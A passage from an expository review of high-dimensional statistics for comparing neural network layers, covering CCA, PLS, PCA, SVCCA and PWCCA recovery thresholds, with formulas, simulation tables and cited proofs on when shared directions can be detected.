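At the threshold the denominator of d reaches zero, so the overlap falls to zero. Pu and colleagues prove that it stays at zero for every weaker direction. Below the threshold, CCA therefore loses the direction as well as the outlier, and the weights it returns are unrelated to the shared feature. Bykhovskaya and Gorin expected their angles to go to 90° below the threshold, and their simulations support this, but they did not prove it. Pu and colleagues' proof does not cover ρ exactly at the threshold. Their formula above the threshold also requires every shared direction to have a different correlation, because if two had the same correlation, any mixture of them would fit equally well.

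The two measures differ because CCA fits its readouts to the probe inputs. In Pu and colleagues' coordinates, the overlap of the weights equals the correlation between the estimated and true readouts on new inputs. In the running example, with ρ = 0.7 and 2,000 inputs, the squared overlap is 0.45, so this correlation is 0.67, compared with 0.73 on the probe inputs. More than half of the estimated readout's variance on new inputs is therefore unrelated to the true readout. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate the estimated direction most strongly could easily misidentify the feature, even though the outlier reflects a real shared direction.

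Pu and colleagues ran simulations with two samples for every variable in the dataset with more variables. At that ratio, the formula predicts a squared overlap of only 0.46 for a true correlation of 0.89. The average over 5,000 repetitions deviated mildly from this prediction at n = 400 and approached it as n grew to 4,000.

The correlation that CCA's two readouts would have on new inputs is the true correlation multiplied by the overlaps on both sides. The table shows how far this can be from their correlation on the probe inputs.

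| True correlation | Top correlation on the 2,000 probe inputs | Squared overlap | Correlation of the same readouts on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

As the true correlation ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the sample correlation rises only from 0.87 to 0.95. The correlation on new inputs changes far more, though it is always lower than the true one. For a direction with ρ = 0.7, the correlation is 0.89 on the probe inputs and 0.32 on new inputs, so neither estimates well what the networks share.

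### Data that are not Gaussian

The threshold and the outlier's position depend little on the assumption that activations are Gaussian, which may not hold. Ma and Yang prove both results for a model in which each dataset is a mixture of a few shared signals plus noise. The noise consists of independent random entries, which any covariance matrix may then mix. The entries can have almost any distribution, provided that the chance of one exceeding a large value t falls faster than 1/t⁴. A finite fourth moment (the average of the fourth power) guarantees this. Ma and Yang believe that the condition cannot be relaxed further.

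Yang (2021), in *Limiting distribution of the sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proves that an outlier still has Gaussian fluctuations around the same position if the noise has slightly more than eight finite moments. But the variance of these fluctuations depends on how heavy the tails of the signal and noise are. The standard deviation of 0.008 above is for Gaussian data, so a confidence interval based on it could be too narrow or too wide for real activations.

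Bykhovskaya and Gorin extend the result for the angles in two ways. The first extension allows non-Gaussian noise with slightly more than four finite moments, but the first four moments of the shared signal must match those of a Gaussian. The second requires Gaussian noise but allows any signal, even a fixed list of values such as 1 for images that contain a dog and 0 for the rest. The same formulas then hold with ρ replaced by the sample correlation between the two true readouts. The second extension is more useful for neural networks because many features that researchers care about are either present or absent.

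Bykhovskaya and Gorin also ran simulations outside the range of their proofs, with the same sizes and the same ρ² = 0.49 as in their main example:

| Noise | First angle | Second angle |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25.2° | 28.4° |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 25.4° | 29.6° |
| t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom | 25.9° | 29.8° |

The t-distribution is the harder test, because its tails are so heavy that its fourth moment is infinite and Ma and Yang's theorem doesn't apply. The agreement is encouraging, but each row is a single simulation at one signal strength, well above the threshold of 0.43. These results give little evidence about whether such heavy tails would make the threshold less sharp or produce false outliers when the datasets share nothing.

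### A missed direction does not look like a low score

When CCA misses a shared direction, the top sample correlation is higher than the direction's true correlation. In the running example, a direction with ρ = 0.5 comes with a top sample correlation of 0.87. Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out that the top sample correlation exceeds the true one on both sides of the threshold. CCA misses a direction when the top sample correlation would have been just as high without it.

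Bao and colleagues prove that, below the threshold, the top few squared correlations match those from some comparison between unrelated datasets of the same size to within roughly 1/n. The top noise value varies much more than this from sample to sample, by an amount on the order of n^(−2/3). With n = 2,000 inputs, the two quantities are about 0.0005 and 0.006. For large layers, a test that uses only the top few squared correlations therefore can't detect the shared direction any better than guessing would.

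The error therefore comes at the next step, when a researcher compares the correlations with their noise level. Someone who ignores the noise level will see 0.87 and wrongly conclude that the networks share a strong feature, and the corresponding direction will be meaningless. Correcting for noise leaves nothing above the noise level, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the networks share nothing. The correction is still worth making, but finding no outliers rules out only shared directions that are clearly above the threshold. Many weak directions together can still raise the sum of squared correlations, as in the earlier example of fifty features with ρ = 0.5, but a single one raises it by only half a standard deviation.

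Above the threshold, the inflation is easy to correct. Substituting the observed outlier for z in the formula for the required ρ² gives an estimate of the true squared correlation. Bao and colleagues tested this with 260 and 130 variables, 2,600 samples and true squared correlations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The estimates averaged 0.800, 0.599, 0.399 and 0.194. Without the correction, the value for the weakest direction would have been about 0.34.

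Counting the outliers is also more reliable than older ways of deciding how many directions two datasets share. With the same numbers of variables but only 1,000 samples, three of the four shared directions are above the threshold. Counting the values clearly above the noise edge gave three in 939 of 1,000 simulations. Two standard criteria for choosing the size of a statistical model were wrong in every simulation, with AIC giving six or more shared directions and BIC giving two or fewer. The datasets share four directions, so three is the correct count only of those CCA can detect. Another method might find the fourth, since Du, Hu and Lepsveridze (2026) prove in *Optimal Spectral Algorithms for Correlated Two-view Models in High Dimensions* that a lower threshold is achievable when the variables on each side are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

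Bao and colleagues, Bykhovskaya and Gorin, and Pu and colleagues all analyse a small ecological dataset that records the abundance of eight plant species and six soil measurements at 45 sites in a Welsh grassland. The top squared correlation is 0.83, well above the noise edge of about 0.53. The correction puts the true correlation at about 0.86, and the estimated angles are 14° and 16°, so the plants and the soil clearly share one direction and CCA recovers it fairly well. The second squared correlation is 0.52, almost exactly at the noise edge. For a dataset of this size, the threshold is a correlation of about 0.43, and the second value would fall at the edge whether there was a second relationship weaker than that or none at all.

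## Shared directions that CCA misses and other methods recover

The grassland data may contain a second link between plants and soil that CCA can't detect. Whether another method could detect it depends on what the researcher knows about the variances within each dataset. CCA assumes nothing about these variances and whitens the data using estimates from the probe inputs. This reduces accuracy and discards any information in the variances that could help find the link. Methods that avoid whitening can find directions that CCA misses, although some also return directions that the two datasets don't share.

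### The limit when the variances are known

Du and colleagues found the lowest threshold that any method can reach in a simplified version of the problem. The activations are Gaussian, and the neurons within each layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which the researcher knows. The layers share one direction, which could be anything. Recovery is then possible only if

$$\rho^2 > \sqrt{c_1c_2}.$$

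CCA's threshold has the same form, except that c1c2 is divided by (1 − c1)(1 − c2). Above the lower threshold, Du and colleagues' method detects the shared direction with an error rate that falls to zero as the layers grow, and its estimate overlaps with the true direction. No method can do either below that threshold, even with unlimited computing time and ρ known in advance.

| Layer widths | Probe inputs | CCA's threshold ρ | Lowest possible threshold ρ |
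|---|---|---|---|
| 512 and 512 | 10,000 | 0.232 | 0.226 |
| 512 and 512 | 2,000 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 512 and 512 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 and 256 | 2,000 | none (every correlation is 1) | 0.72 |

With 2,000 inputs, CCA misses shared features with ρ between about 0.51 and 0.59 that the better method recovers. With 10,000 inputs, this range almost disappears. With 1,024 inputs, where c1 = c2 = 0.5, CCA recovers no shared features.

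When both layers have width p, the best method needs more than p/ρ² inputs and CCA needs more than p/ρ² + p. The difference is always p inputs, however weak the feature. For p = 512, the thresholds are 2,048 and 2,560 inputs at ρ = 0.5, and 51,200 and 51,712 at ρ = 0.1.

### The matrix that reaches the limit

Du and colleagues' method takes the top eigenvector of one matrix built from both representations. Write κ for the threshold correlation (c1c2)^(1/4), and scale every neuron to variance 1. In the notation used here, the matrix is

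$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -\dfrac{\kappa}{c_1}\,\Sigma_X & \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{c_1c_2}}\,\Sigma_{XY} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{c_1c_2}}\,\Sigma_{XY}^{\top} & -\dfrac{\kappa}{c_2}\,\Sigma_Y \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first p entries of the eigenvector are the weights a of a readout from the first network, and the other q entries are the weights b of a readout from the second. Among all vectors (a, b) of length 1, the top eigenvector maximises

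$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{c_1c_2}}\operatorname{cov}(Xa,Yb) \;-\; \frac{\kappa}{c_1}\operatorname{var}(Xa) \;-\; \frac{\kappa}{c_2}\operatorname{var}(Yb),$$

where the covariance and variances are those of the sample. The off-diagonal blocks of W supply the first term, which favours readouts that vary together. With those blocks alone, the method would be PLS. The diagonal blocks subtract a penalty for readouts that vary a lot on these particular inputs. Every direction has the same true variance, so a high sample variance is luck, and it inflates the covariance.

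CCA handles the same chance variation by dividing by the sample variances, which overcorrects. With 512 neurons and 2,000 inputs, the sample variances of different directions range from 0.24 to 2.27, although the true variances are all 1. Whitening roughly doubles the scale of the directions with the smallest sample variances, along with any chance covariance they have.

The size of the penalty comes from the likelihood. If two readouts x and y have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the log-likelihood of the data, compared with no correlation, is a constant plus a multiple of the sum over inputs of 2xy − ρx² − ρy². Apart from scaling for the layer widths, W has this form with κ in place of ρ. Du and colleagues arrived at this form through equations from the physics of disordered magnets, and substituted κ themselves. With this substitution, the researcher doesn't need to know ρ, because κ depends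 only on the layer widths and the number of inputs. The largest eigenvalue that noise produces is also fixed, at (1 − κ²)/κ.

The test used 10,000 samples with 5,000 variables on each side, a size at which CCA can recover nothing. The noise edge, the largest eigenvalue expected from noise alone, is 0.707. With a true correlation of 0.85, the top eigenvalue was 0.729, close to the predicted 0.734, and the second was 0.704, just below the edge. Over 50 trials at each of many correlations, the average overlap with the true directions began to climb steeply at a true correlation of 0.707, the predicted threshold.

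Real neurons have unequal variances and are correlated. A researcher who knew each layer's true covariance matrix could use it to whiten the activations exactly and then apply the theorem, but in practice the matrix has to be estimated from data. Running extra inputs through just one network would help estimate its matrix. But if they can go through both networks, it is easier to add them to the comparison, since 512 extra inputs close the gap between CCA and the optimum for 512-neuron layers. Du and colleagues point out that CCA covers the more general case of arbitrary, unknown covariances.

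The theorem is therefore useful here mainly as a limit on what any method can recover, since not knowing the covariances can only make the problem harder. With 512-neuron layers and 2,000 inputs, neither CCA nor any other method that has only the same Gaussian data can recover a single shared direction with ρ = 0.4. For directions with ρ between 0.51 and 0.59, the theorem leaves open whether a method could succeed without knowing the covariances.

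### A shared signal with noise of its own in each network

So far the shared direction has had the same variance as every other direction. A feature that a network represents strongly adds variance along its direction, which provides more information for detecting it.

Suppose each network tracks a latent variable, a hidden quantity that takes one value per input. The network writes it along one direction in activation space with variance λ², and adds noise with variance σ² in every direction. The two networks' latent variables have correlation c (no subscript, to distinguish it from c1 and c2). The best readout from a network correlates with its own latent variable at 1/√(1 + σ²/λ²). Multiplying the three correlations along the path from one readout to the other, and squaring, gives

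$$\rho^2 = \frac{c^2}{\left(1+\sigma_x^2/\lambda_x^2\right)\left(1+\sigma_y^2/\lambda_y^2\right)}.$$

If both networks encode exactly the same quantity (c = 1) and the signal variance equals the noise variance in each, ρ is only 0.5. With 512-neuron layers and 2,000 inputs, CCA misses this feature, even though its direction has twice the variance of any other direction in either network.

Keup and Zdeborová (2024), in *Optimal thresholds and algorithms for a model of multi-modal learning*, compared CCA and PLS with the best possible method in this model. In one comparison, with c = 0.75, λ = 2 and σ = 1 in both datasets, CCA needs 3.78 samples per variable and the best possible method needs 0.04. For 512-neuron layers, that is about 1,935 inputs for CCA and 21 for the best method.

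CCA needs so many more samples mainly because whitening removes the difference in variance between directions. The signal direction has five times the variance of any other, so by the standard formula, principal component analysis (PCA) of either dataset alone begins to find it at 0.0625 samples per variable. Using the pairing between the datasets lowers this requirement only to 0.04, so pairing explains little of the gap. The conversion gives ρ = 0.6 here, and CCA would need the same 3.78 samples per variable for any direction with that ρ, whatever its variance.

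In a second comparison, Keup and Zdeborová fixed four samples per variable and λ = 1, kept c at 0.75, and raised the noise level σ. CCA lost the signal once σ exceeded 0.55, while the optimal threshold is 1.58 by their formula. PLS came close to the optimum in both performance and threshold.

For two datasets with equal widths and equal signal strengths, the optimum has a short formula. Recovery is possible if

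$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\sigma^2} > \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{1+c^2}},$$

whereas PCA of one dataset needs λ²/σ² > √c1. Even with identical latent variables, a second dataset therefore lowers the required signal variance only by a factor of √2. Keup and Zdeborová derived the optimum with a message-passing algorithm that has to know the signal strengths. Du and colleagues later reached it with another block matrix, and removed the need to know the strengths by trying a grid of candidate values. Li (2025), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models*, reached the same threshold by a quite different route, counting weighted cycles that switch between the two datasets.

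### The threshold for PLS

Keup and Zdeborová had only simulations for PLS. Mergny and Zdeborová (2025), in *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models*, then proved that PLS has its own sharp threshold. As in the proof for CCA, a singular value can lie above the noise range only if it makes the determinant of a certain matrix zero. For PLS, this matrix is four-by-four. When no singular value lies above the noise range, the PLS directions are asymptotically unrelated to the signal.

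Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, analysed a more general model at about the same time with different techniques. For equal widths and equal signal strengths, their equations reduce to

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\sigma^2} > \frac{c_1L}{1+c\sqrt{1+L}}, \qquad L = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+8c_1}}{2c_1}.$$

The two papers give the same noise edge, and the same signal when the latent variables are uncorrelated. Their equations differ for correlated latent variables, and a limiting case shows which to use. When the latent variables are identical and there are far fewer inputs than neurons, the top squared singular value must be (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) in suitable units, where s₁ and s₂ are the two signal strengths, each measured as λ²n/(σ²p). If both strengths are 1, Léger and Chatelain's equation gives the correct value of 4, while the one in the 2025 version of Mergny and Zdeborová's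 paper gives about 3.25. The difference seems to come from a term in Mergny and Zdeborová's determinant that they set to zero, although it is proportional to the latent correlation. The PLS figures below therefore use Léger and Chatelain's equation.

The table gives the smallest signal-to-noise ratio λ²/σ² at which each method begins to work, for two 512-neuron layers and 2,000 inputs.

| Latent correlation c | CCA | PLS | PCA of each layer | Optimum |
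|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 2.75 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | never | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | never | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

CCA never finds the shared direction in the last two rows because ρ can't exceed c, which is below CCA's threshold of 0.59 in those rows. The PCA column shows when PCA finds the direction in each layer. PCA does not show that the two directions carry the same feature, so the researcher would still have to correlate the two readouts.

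### Does PLS beat PCA?

In the lower half of the table, PLS does worse than PCA, which ignores the pairing. Mergny and Zdeborová pointed out that when the latent correlation is small but not zero, PCA of a single dataset can detect a signal that PLS misses. PLS uses only the cross-covariance, to which a weakly correlated signal contributes little. It leaves out the signal's variance within each dataset, which PCA uses. Keup and Zdeborová had already seen the effect in simulations with c = 0.04 and as many samples as variables. PLS lost the signal at a noise level of about 0.74, close to the 0.73 predicted by the formula above, whereas the optimum was about 1.

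Léger and Chatelain seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that PLS detects all the shared directions whenever separate PCA does, and that PLS also works in some cases where PCA fails. The two results can both be right because their proof assumes identical latent variables (c = 1) and leaves out private components, which are high-variance directions that only one dataset has. They also count PCA as successful only if it succeeds in both datasets.

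The first assumption matters most. With 512-neuron layers and equal signal strengths, PLS has the lower threshold only if c is above 0.68 for 2,000 inputs, or above 0.81 for 10,000. PCA's threshold falls faster than that of PLS as the number of inputs grows, so the range of c where PLS has the advantage narrows towards perfect correlation. Two separately trained networks could easily represent related but not identical versions of a quantity, in which case Léger and Chatelain's theorem doesn't apply.

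Léger and Chatelain count a method as successful only if it finds the direction in both networks, which matters when the signal strengths differ. With c = 1 and the same layers, if λ²/σ² is 0.6 in the first network and 0.1 in the second, PCA finds the direction only in the first, where the strength is above PCA's threshold of 0.51. PLS finds it in neither. Both methods fail by this criterion, but someone who wanted only the first network's direction would choose PCA. If the strengths are 1 and 0.2, PLS finds the direction in both networks, while PCA still misses it in the second. Mergny and Zdeborová describe this as the strong dataset lifting the weak one, and regard it as the situation in which PLS is most useful. The stricter criterion seems right for deciding whether two networks share a feature, because a direction found in only one network is not evidence of sharing.

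Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2025), in *Better Together*, use the same criterion and also assume identical latent variables. They too find that the cross-covariance beats separate PCA, most clearly when variables outnumber samples. Their analysis uses an approximate version of the model, which they checked with simulations of the full one. They also tried PCA on the two datasets placed side by side, which uses both within-dataset covariances as well as the cross-covariance. PLS still detected weaker signals in a simulation with 100 samples, 100 variables on one side and 2,000 on the other. The signal variance in the wide dataset was 2.25 times the noise variance. By the exact formulas, PLS can then detect the signal if the same ratio in the narrow dataset is at least 0.88, while side-by-side PCA needs 2.33. The wide dataset's own covariance matrix contains so much chance correlation that including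 it in side-by-side PCA does more harm than good, although the optimal method does include it with a small weight.

### Directions that PLS reports but the datasets do not share

All the comparisons so far favour methods that use variance, because the noise was the same in every direction. Private components can work against these methods. Léger and Chatelain prove that a strong enough private component produces an outlier in the cross-covariance, even if nothing in the other dataset corresponds to it, because a large signal can have a large chance covariance with the other dataset's noise. In one of their simulations, with 8,000 samples, 800 variables in one dataset and 4,000 in the other, the cross-covariance had four outliers even though each dataset had two private components and the datasets had nothing in common.

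For 512-neuron layers and 2,000 inputs, a private component produces a false outlier in PLS once its variance exceeds 1.37 times the noise variance. One of the two PLS directions then lines up with the private component, and its partner in the other network is noise. CCA avoids this error because whitening reduces a private component to the same variance as everything else. This is a serious advantage for neural networks, whose layers often have a few directions of very high variance. An outlier from CCA shows, for Gaussian data, that the networks share a direction, whereas one from PLS shows only that at least one network has a strong direction.

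PLS can also count a shared feature twice, producing two outliers, if the latent variables are correlated but not identical. Mergny and Zdeborová found this, as did Léger and Chatelain. When Léger and Chatelain simulated two shared components, one with a latent correlation of only 0.2, three outliers appeared. Both directions in the extra pair contain part of the signal, and Mergny and Zdeborová work out how to rotate them to get a better estimate. When there are several shared features, the PLS directions generally converge to mixtures of them, and this mixing disappears only for very strong signals or in special cases. A researcher could therefore correctly conclude that the networks share something but misidentify what it is.

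### What the lower bounds leave open

Du and colleagues' strong impossibility result applies to one unknown direction that could point anywhere in activation space. Features in a trained network may have more structure, so the result may not apply to them.

If a feature involves only a few neurons, a search restricted to small groups of neurons has far fewer directions to consider. Keup and Zdeborová examined a case in which 2% of the variables in each dataset carry the signal, with as many samples as variables. Their efficient algorithm works up to a noise level of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for one dataset alone. Recovery is possible in principle up to 0.71, but no known fast method works between 0.61 and 0.71. Li proves that, under mild conditions on the signal, a broad class of efficient algorithms, those based on low-degree polynomials of the data, fails beyond the efficient threshold.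 This is evidence that no fast method can close the gap. Exhaustive search, the obvious alternative, would mean checking about 3 × 10²⁰ groups of ten neurons in a 512-neuron layer.

A shared direction is much easier to detect when a researcher already has a candidate direction in each network, for instance from a probe trained on other inputs. The researcher then only has to measure one correlation instead of searching. On 2,000 inputs, chance correlations between two fixed readouts are typically about 0.02, so a true correlation of 0.4 would be unmistakable, even though no method could find the same direction from scratch.

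The bound also applies only to detecting a single direction with near certainty, so it doesn't rule out detecting many weak features together from the sum of squared correlations. The proof covers only Gaussian activations. Du and colleagues expect their results to extend to other kinds of noise, but a feature that is inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few has a distinctive distribution, and a method that used the shape of that distribution as well as its variance might find the feature below the Gaussian limit.

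## What SVCCA's truncation step keeps and discards

SVCCA also uses the variance within each layer, but only to choose which principal components to keep before running ordinary CCA. Cutting each layer to d components lowers CCA's threshold, because d replaces p and q in the formula. The cut also removes any feature outside the kept components, however strongly the two networks share it.

### What the cut gains

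When both layers keep d components, the threshold is √(d/(n − d)). For two 512-neuron layers and 2,000 inputs, keeping 50 components in each lowers it from 0.59 to 0.16, and the top correlation from pure noise falls from 0.87 to 0.31. With 50 components, one perfectly shared feature raises the mean squared correlation from 0.025 to 0.044, which is about 28 standard deviations, compared with two when all 512 are kept.

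These figures assume that the cut leaves the shared feature intact, but the noise level doesn't depend on that assumption. SVCCA runs PCA on each layer separately, so if the layers are unrelated and Gaussian, the kept components have the same noise level as two unrelated 50-neuron layers.

The choice of d affects every correlation in the list. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) prove in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* that keeping more components never lowers any of the sample correlations. In their simulation, each dataset had 30 samples and 20 variables, a size at which plain CCA gives at least ten correlations of exactly 1. The datasets shared three signals, with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each also had two stronger private signals. All the estimated correlations were too high when more than five components were kept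 per dataset, and the estimates for the shared signals were too low when fewer than five were kept. Keeping the shared signals meant keeping the private ones too, because the private signals had higher variance.

A cut can also remove part of a feature. If the components kept from the two networks can reproduce fractions w_x and w_y of the variance of their true readouts, the population correlation falls from ρ to ρ√(w_x w_y). In the earlier two-neuron example, SVCCA's cut removed less than 1% of the variance, but the discarded component was needed to separate the shared quantity s from the private signal. The one component kept was almost entirely private signal and reproduced only 8% of the variance of s, so the correlation fell from 1 to 0.08.

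### Two shared features under two rules

Suppose two 512-neuron layers share two features, each with ρ = 0.5, and a researcher has 2,000 inputs. One feature carries 5% of each layer's variance and the other carries 0.05%. Each lies along its own principal component, and for now the sample components match the true ones. The other 510 directions are private, and the k-th largest has variance proportional to 1/k, 1/k² or 1/k³. The table shows what SVCCA finds if it keeps 99% of the variance.

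| Variances of the private directions | Rank of the 5% feature | Rank of the 0.05% feature | Components kept | Threshold ρ | Features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 3 | 280 | 477 | 0.56 | neither |
| 1/k² | 4 | 35 | 54 | 0.17 | both |
| 1/k³ | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0.06 | only the 5% one |

Plain CCA would find neither feature in any of these layers. A rule that keeps the top ten components would find the 5% feature in all of them, with a threshold of 0.07, and would always discard the other feature.

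The 99% rule keeps the small feature only if that feature and all smaller components together account for more than 1% of the variance. Whether the feature is kept therefore depends on how much variance lies in unrelated directions. When variance falls slowly from one component to the next, the rule keeps the feature but also so many other components that CCA can't detect the feature.

The result also depends on which version of the rule the researcher uses. The version in the SVCCA paper's appendix, which keeps 99% of the summed singular values, would keep 477 components instead of 54 in the 1/k² layers, and CCA would find neither feature. In the 1/k³ layers, it would keep 297 components instead of 7, and CCA would find both features. If a paper reports only "SVCCA with a 99% cut", readers can't tell which version it used.

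### Features that PCA misses

With a limited number of inputs, the sample components don't match the true ones, so this step can lose even the feature with the most variance in the layer. The PCA threshold mentioned in the comparison with PLS is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, after the mathematicians who discovered it in 2005. Bykhovskaya and Gorin describe it as parallel to what happens in CCA.

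Write s for the signal-to-noise ratio λ²/σ² used there. A feature produces a visible principal component only if

$$s > \sqrt{c_1} = \sqrt{p/n}.$$

Above this threshold, the variance of the top sample component, in units of σ², and its squared overlap with the true direction converge to

$$(1+s)\left(1+\frac{c_1}{s}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-c_1/s^2}{1+c_1/s}.$$

Below this threshold, the top component has the variance that noise alone would give, (1 + √c1)², and zero overlap with the feature. The feature is spread thinly over many components, none of which resembles it.

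With 512 neurons and 2,000 inputs, a feature at the threshold, s = 0.51, adds about 0.1% to the layer's total variance, so PCA is fairly sensitive. Above the threshold, the overlap rises quickly, to 0.20 at s = 0.6 and 0.59 at s = 1.

Suppose two networks encode the same quantity with s = 0.4 in each, so the true correlation between their best readouts is 0.29. If the researcher knew the true principal components, keeping ten of them would lower CCA's threshold to 0.07, and the feature would be easy to find. But PCA computed from the sample doesn't place the feature in its top ten components, so truncation removes it and CCA can't find it.

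Truncating with PCA before running CCA reduces the number of inputs needed by a smaller proportion when the feature is weak. PCA needs more than p/s² inputs to detect a feature of strength s among p neurons. If both networks encode the same quantity equally strongly, plain CCA needs more than p/s² + 2p/s + 2p. With 512 neurons, the thresholds are 2,048 inputs for PCA and 5,120 for plain CCA at s = 0.5, and 51,200 and 62,464 at s = 0.1.

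### Informative CCA

Asendorf and Nadakuditi proposed informative CCA, which bases the cut on the number of signals. Prasadan (2025) explains in *Sliding Window Informative Canonical Correlation Analysis* that the method replaces each dataset with a low-rank approximation that has as many components as the dataset has signals, and then applies CCA.

We can use the PCA formulas to work out when this succeeds. If each layer contains one signal, informative CCA keeps one component from each layer and correlates the two. When both networks encode the same quantity with equal strength, that correlation converges to (s² − c1)/(s² + s) above PCA's threshold and to zero below it. The table compares informative CCA with plain CCA for 512-neuron layers and 2,000 inputs.

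| Signal-to-noise ratio s | True correlation | Top correlation, plain CCA | Correlation, informative CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.87 (noise) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.87 (noise) | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 (noise) | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Chance correlations between two single components are only about 0.02 here, so even a correlation of 0.11 is clear evidence of a shared feature. Informative CCA underestimates the true correlation because the components are imperfect, while plain CCA overestimates it.

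SVCCA's 99% rule would do little in this setting. With s = 1, it would keep about 494 of the 512 components, because the noise directions together hold nearly all the variance. The threshold would fall only from 0.59 to 0.57, and SVCCA would miss a feature that informative CCA finds with a single component. A percentage of variance does not indicate where the noise begins. Song and colleagues similarly criticize rules that keep a set percentage of the variance, such as 70%, which they say work only in specific scenarios.

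Asendorf and Nadakuditi's informative CCA is worse than plain CCA for a feature that is noise-free but has low variance. Suppose both networks store a quantity without noise, in a direction with one fifth of the variance of every other direction. Plain CCA finds it on 2,000 inputs with a correlation of exactly 1. PCA ranks it last, so informative CCA discards it and SVCCA loses most of it. Informative CCA suits noisy features with relatively high variance. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of feature two networks share, so it seems sensible to run both plain and informative CCA.

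Informative CCA also requires the number of signals in each layer. Nadakuditi, in *Fundamental Limit of Sample Eigenvalue Based Detection of Signals in Colored Noise*, argues that with relatively few samples, methods based on sample eigenvalues may unavoidably undercount weak signals. Prasadan's guarantee, for a version that handles streaming data, assumes that the number of signals is known, that their strengths stay above a fixed minimum and that the error in the principal components shrinks to zero. It therefore doesn't cover features near PCA's threshold, where the components remain inaccurate however large the layers are.

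Song and colleagues instead choose the number of components and the number of shared signals together, using a classical significance test adapted to truncated data. In their simulations, this worked well with very few samples. However, they assume that only a few private signals have more variance than the shared ones. A pair of networks could easily violate this assumption. In the 1/k layers, for example, the 0.05% feature ranks behind 278 private directions.

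### What PWCCA's weights do

If a direction lies along a principal component and is spread evenly over the neurons, PWCCA weights it in proportion to the square root of its variance. The 5% feature therefore gets ten times the weight of the 0.05% feature, although it has a hundred times the variance.

Neither has much effect on the score. If all the canonical directions lie along principal components, the 0.05% feature gets 0.1% of the total weight in the 1/k layers, 0.4% in the 1/k² layers and 0.9% in the 1/k³ layers. Even if its correlation went from 0 to 1, the score would rise by less than 0.01. Its weight in the 1/k² and 1/k³ layers is still more than the 0.2% it would get in a plain mean, because most of the other directions are even smaller.

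The weights also depend on how a feature is spread over the neurons, because the formula adds up absolute values. A feature carried by a single neuron gets about one eighteenth of the weight of an equally variable feature spread over all 512. This is odd for a score used in interpretability, where single-neuron features are often the easiest to study.

Morcos and colleagues tested the weights on artificial data in which two networks shared some directions but not others. As the proportion of shared directions fell, the unweighted mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure, PWCCA stayed fairly accurate, and SVCCA fell in between. Under the formula, the weights can help in this way only if the shared directions account for more of the activations than the others do. They don't in the two-neuron example, where weighting lowered the score.

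Weighting doesn't reduce sampling noise. For two unrelated layers, the canonical directions are random and their weights are unrelated to their correlations, so PWCCA gives about the same score as the plain mean. It also doesn't lower CCA's threshold. When Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on correct and on random labels, they removed low-variance directions before weighting the rest, so they could have discarded a small shared feature.

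### Are low-variance directions noise?

The cut and the weights both rely on the premise that small directions matter little. Raghu and colleagues write that many low-variance directions are "primarily noise". Their main evidence is the experiment in which 25 directions of a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the full accuracy on a ten-class set of small photographs. But they ranked those directions by how well two networks agreed on them, so the experiment doesn't compare high-variance directions with low-variance ones. When they kept the most active neurons instead, they needed far more of them to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that the size of activations is not a good guide to their importance, although a neuron's activity isn't quite the same as a component's variance.

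Accuracy is also a weak test of what a layer contains. If a 512-dimensional layer feeds directly into ten class outputs, ten suitably chosen directions are enough to reproduce every output exactly. The remaining 502 directions could encode information about the photograph that the outputs don't depend on, and a second network could encode the same information.

Morcos and colleagues compared layers during training with their final state, in both image classifiers and language models. Many of the correlations kept changing after performance had levelled off. They then picked the 100 directions that had settled earliest and the 100 that had settled least. The settled ones stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others soon became uncorrelated with their earlier versions. The researchers concluded that the unstable directions probably represent noise. This is better evidence than accuracy,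 since two networks are unlikely to share a direction that doesn't last in one of them. But the study sorted the directions by stability, and a stable direction can have low variance, so SVCCA's truncation could still discard it.

"Noise" is also a slightly misleading word here. A trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same image, so even the smallest component of those activations is a fixed function of the input. That component may be useless or peculiar to one training run, but it isn't random like measurement error, and its small size doesn't prevent another network from having it too.

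Statisticians have raised the same objection about data in general. *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) warns that reducing each dataset separately may overlook features with low variance but high covariance, and that this can get worse when the shared signals are weak and poorly sampled. In *When Are the Most Informative Components for Inference Also the Principal Components?* (2013), Nadakuditi points out that the usual justification for keeping the largest components is a theorem about approximating the noisy data, not recovering the signal in it. He gives a counterexample in which the largest components are not the most informative.

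Most low-variance directions in most layers may well be noise. But SVCCA can detect the particular feature a researcher is looking for only if truncation doesn't discard it, and experiments that sort directions by agreement or stability can't establish that. A direct test would remove components in order of variance and measure what the network can no longer do.

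## Tests on trained networks where the answer is known

Testing a similarity score on trained networks requires some networks whose similarity is known in advance. Several groups have built such tests from networks that differ only in their random seed, solve the same task, or learned to rely on different features. CCA-based scores do badly on many of these tests, though often for reasons that have little to do with the recovery threshold.

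### Finding the same layer in another network

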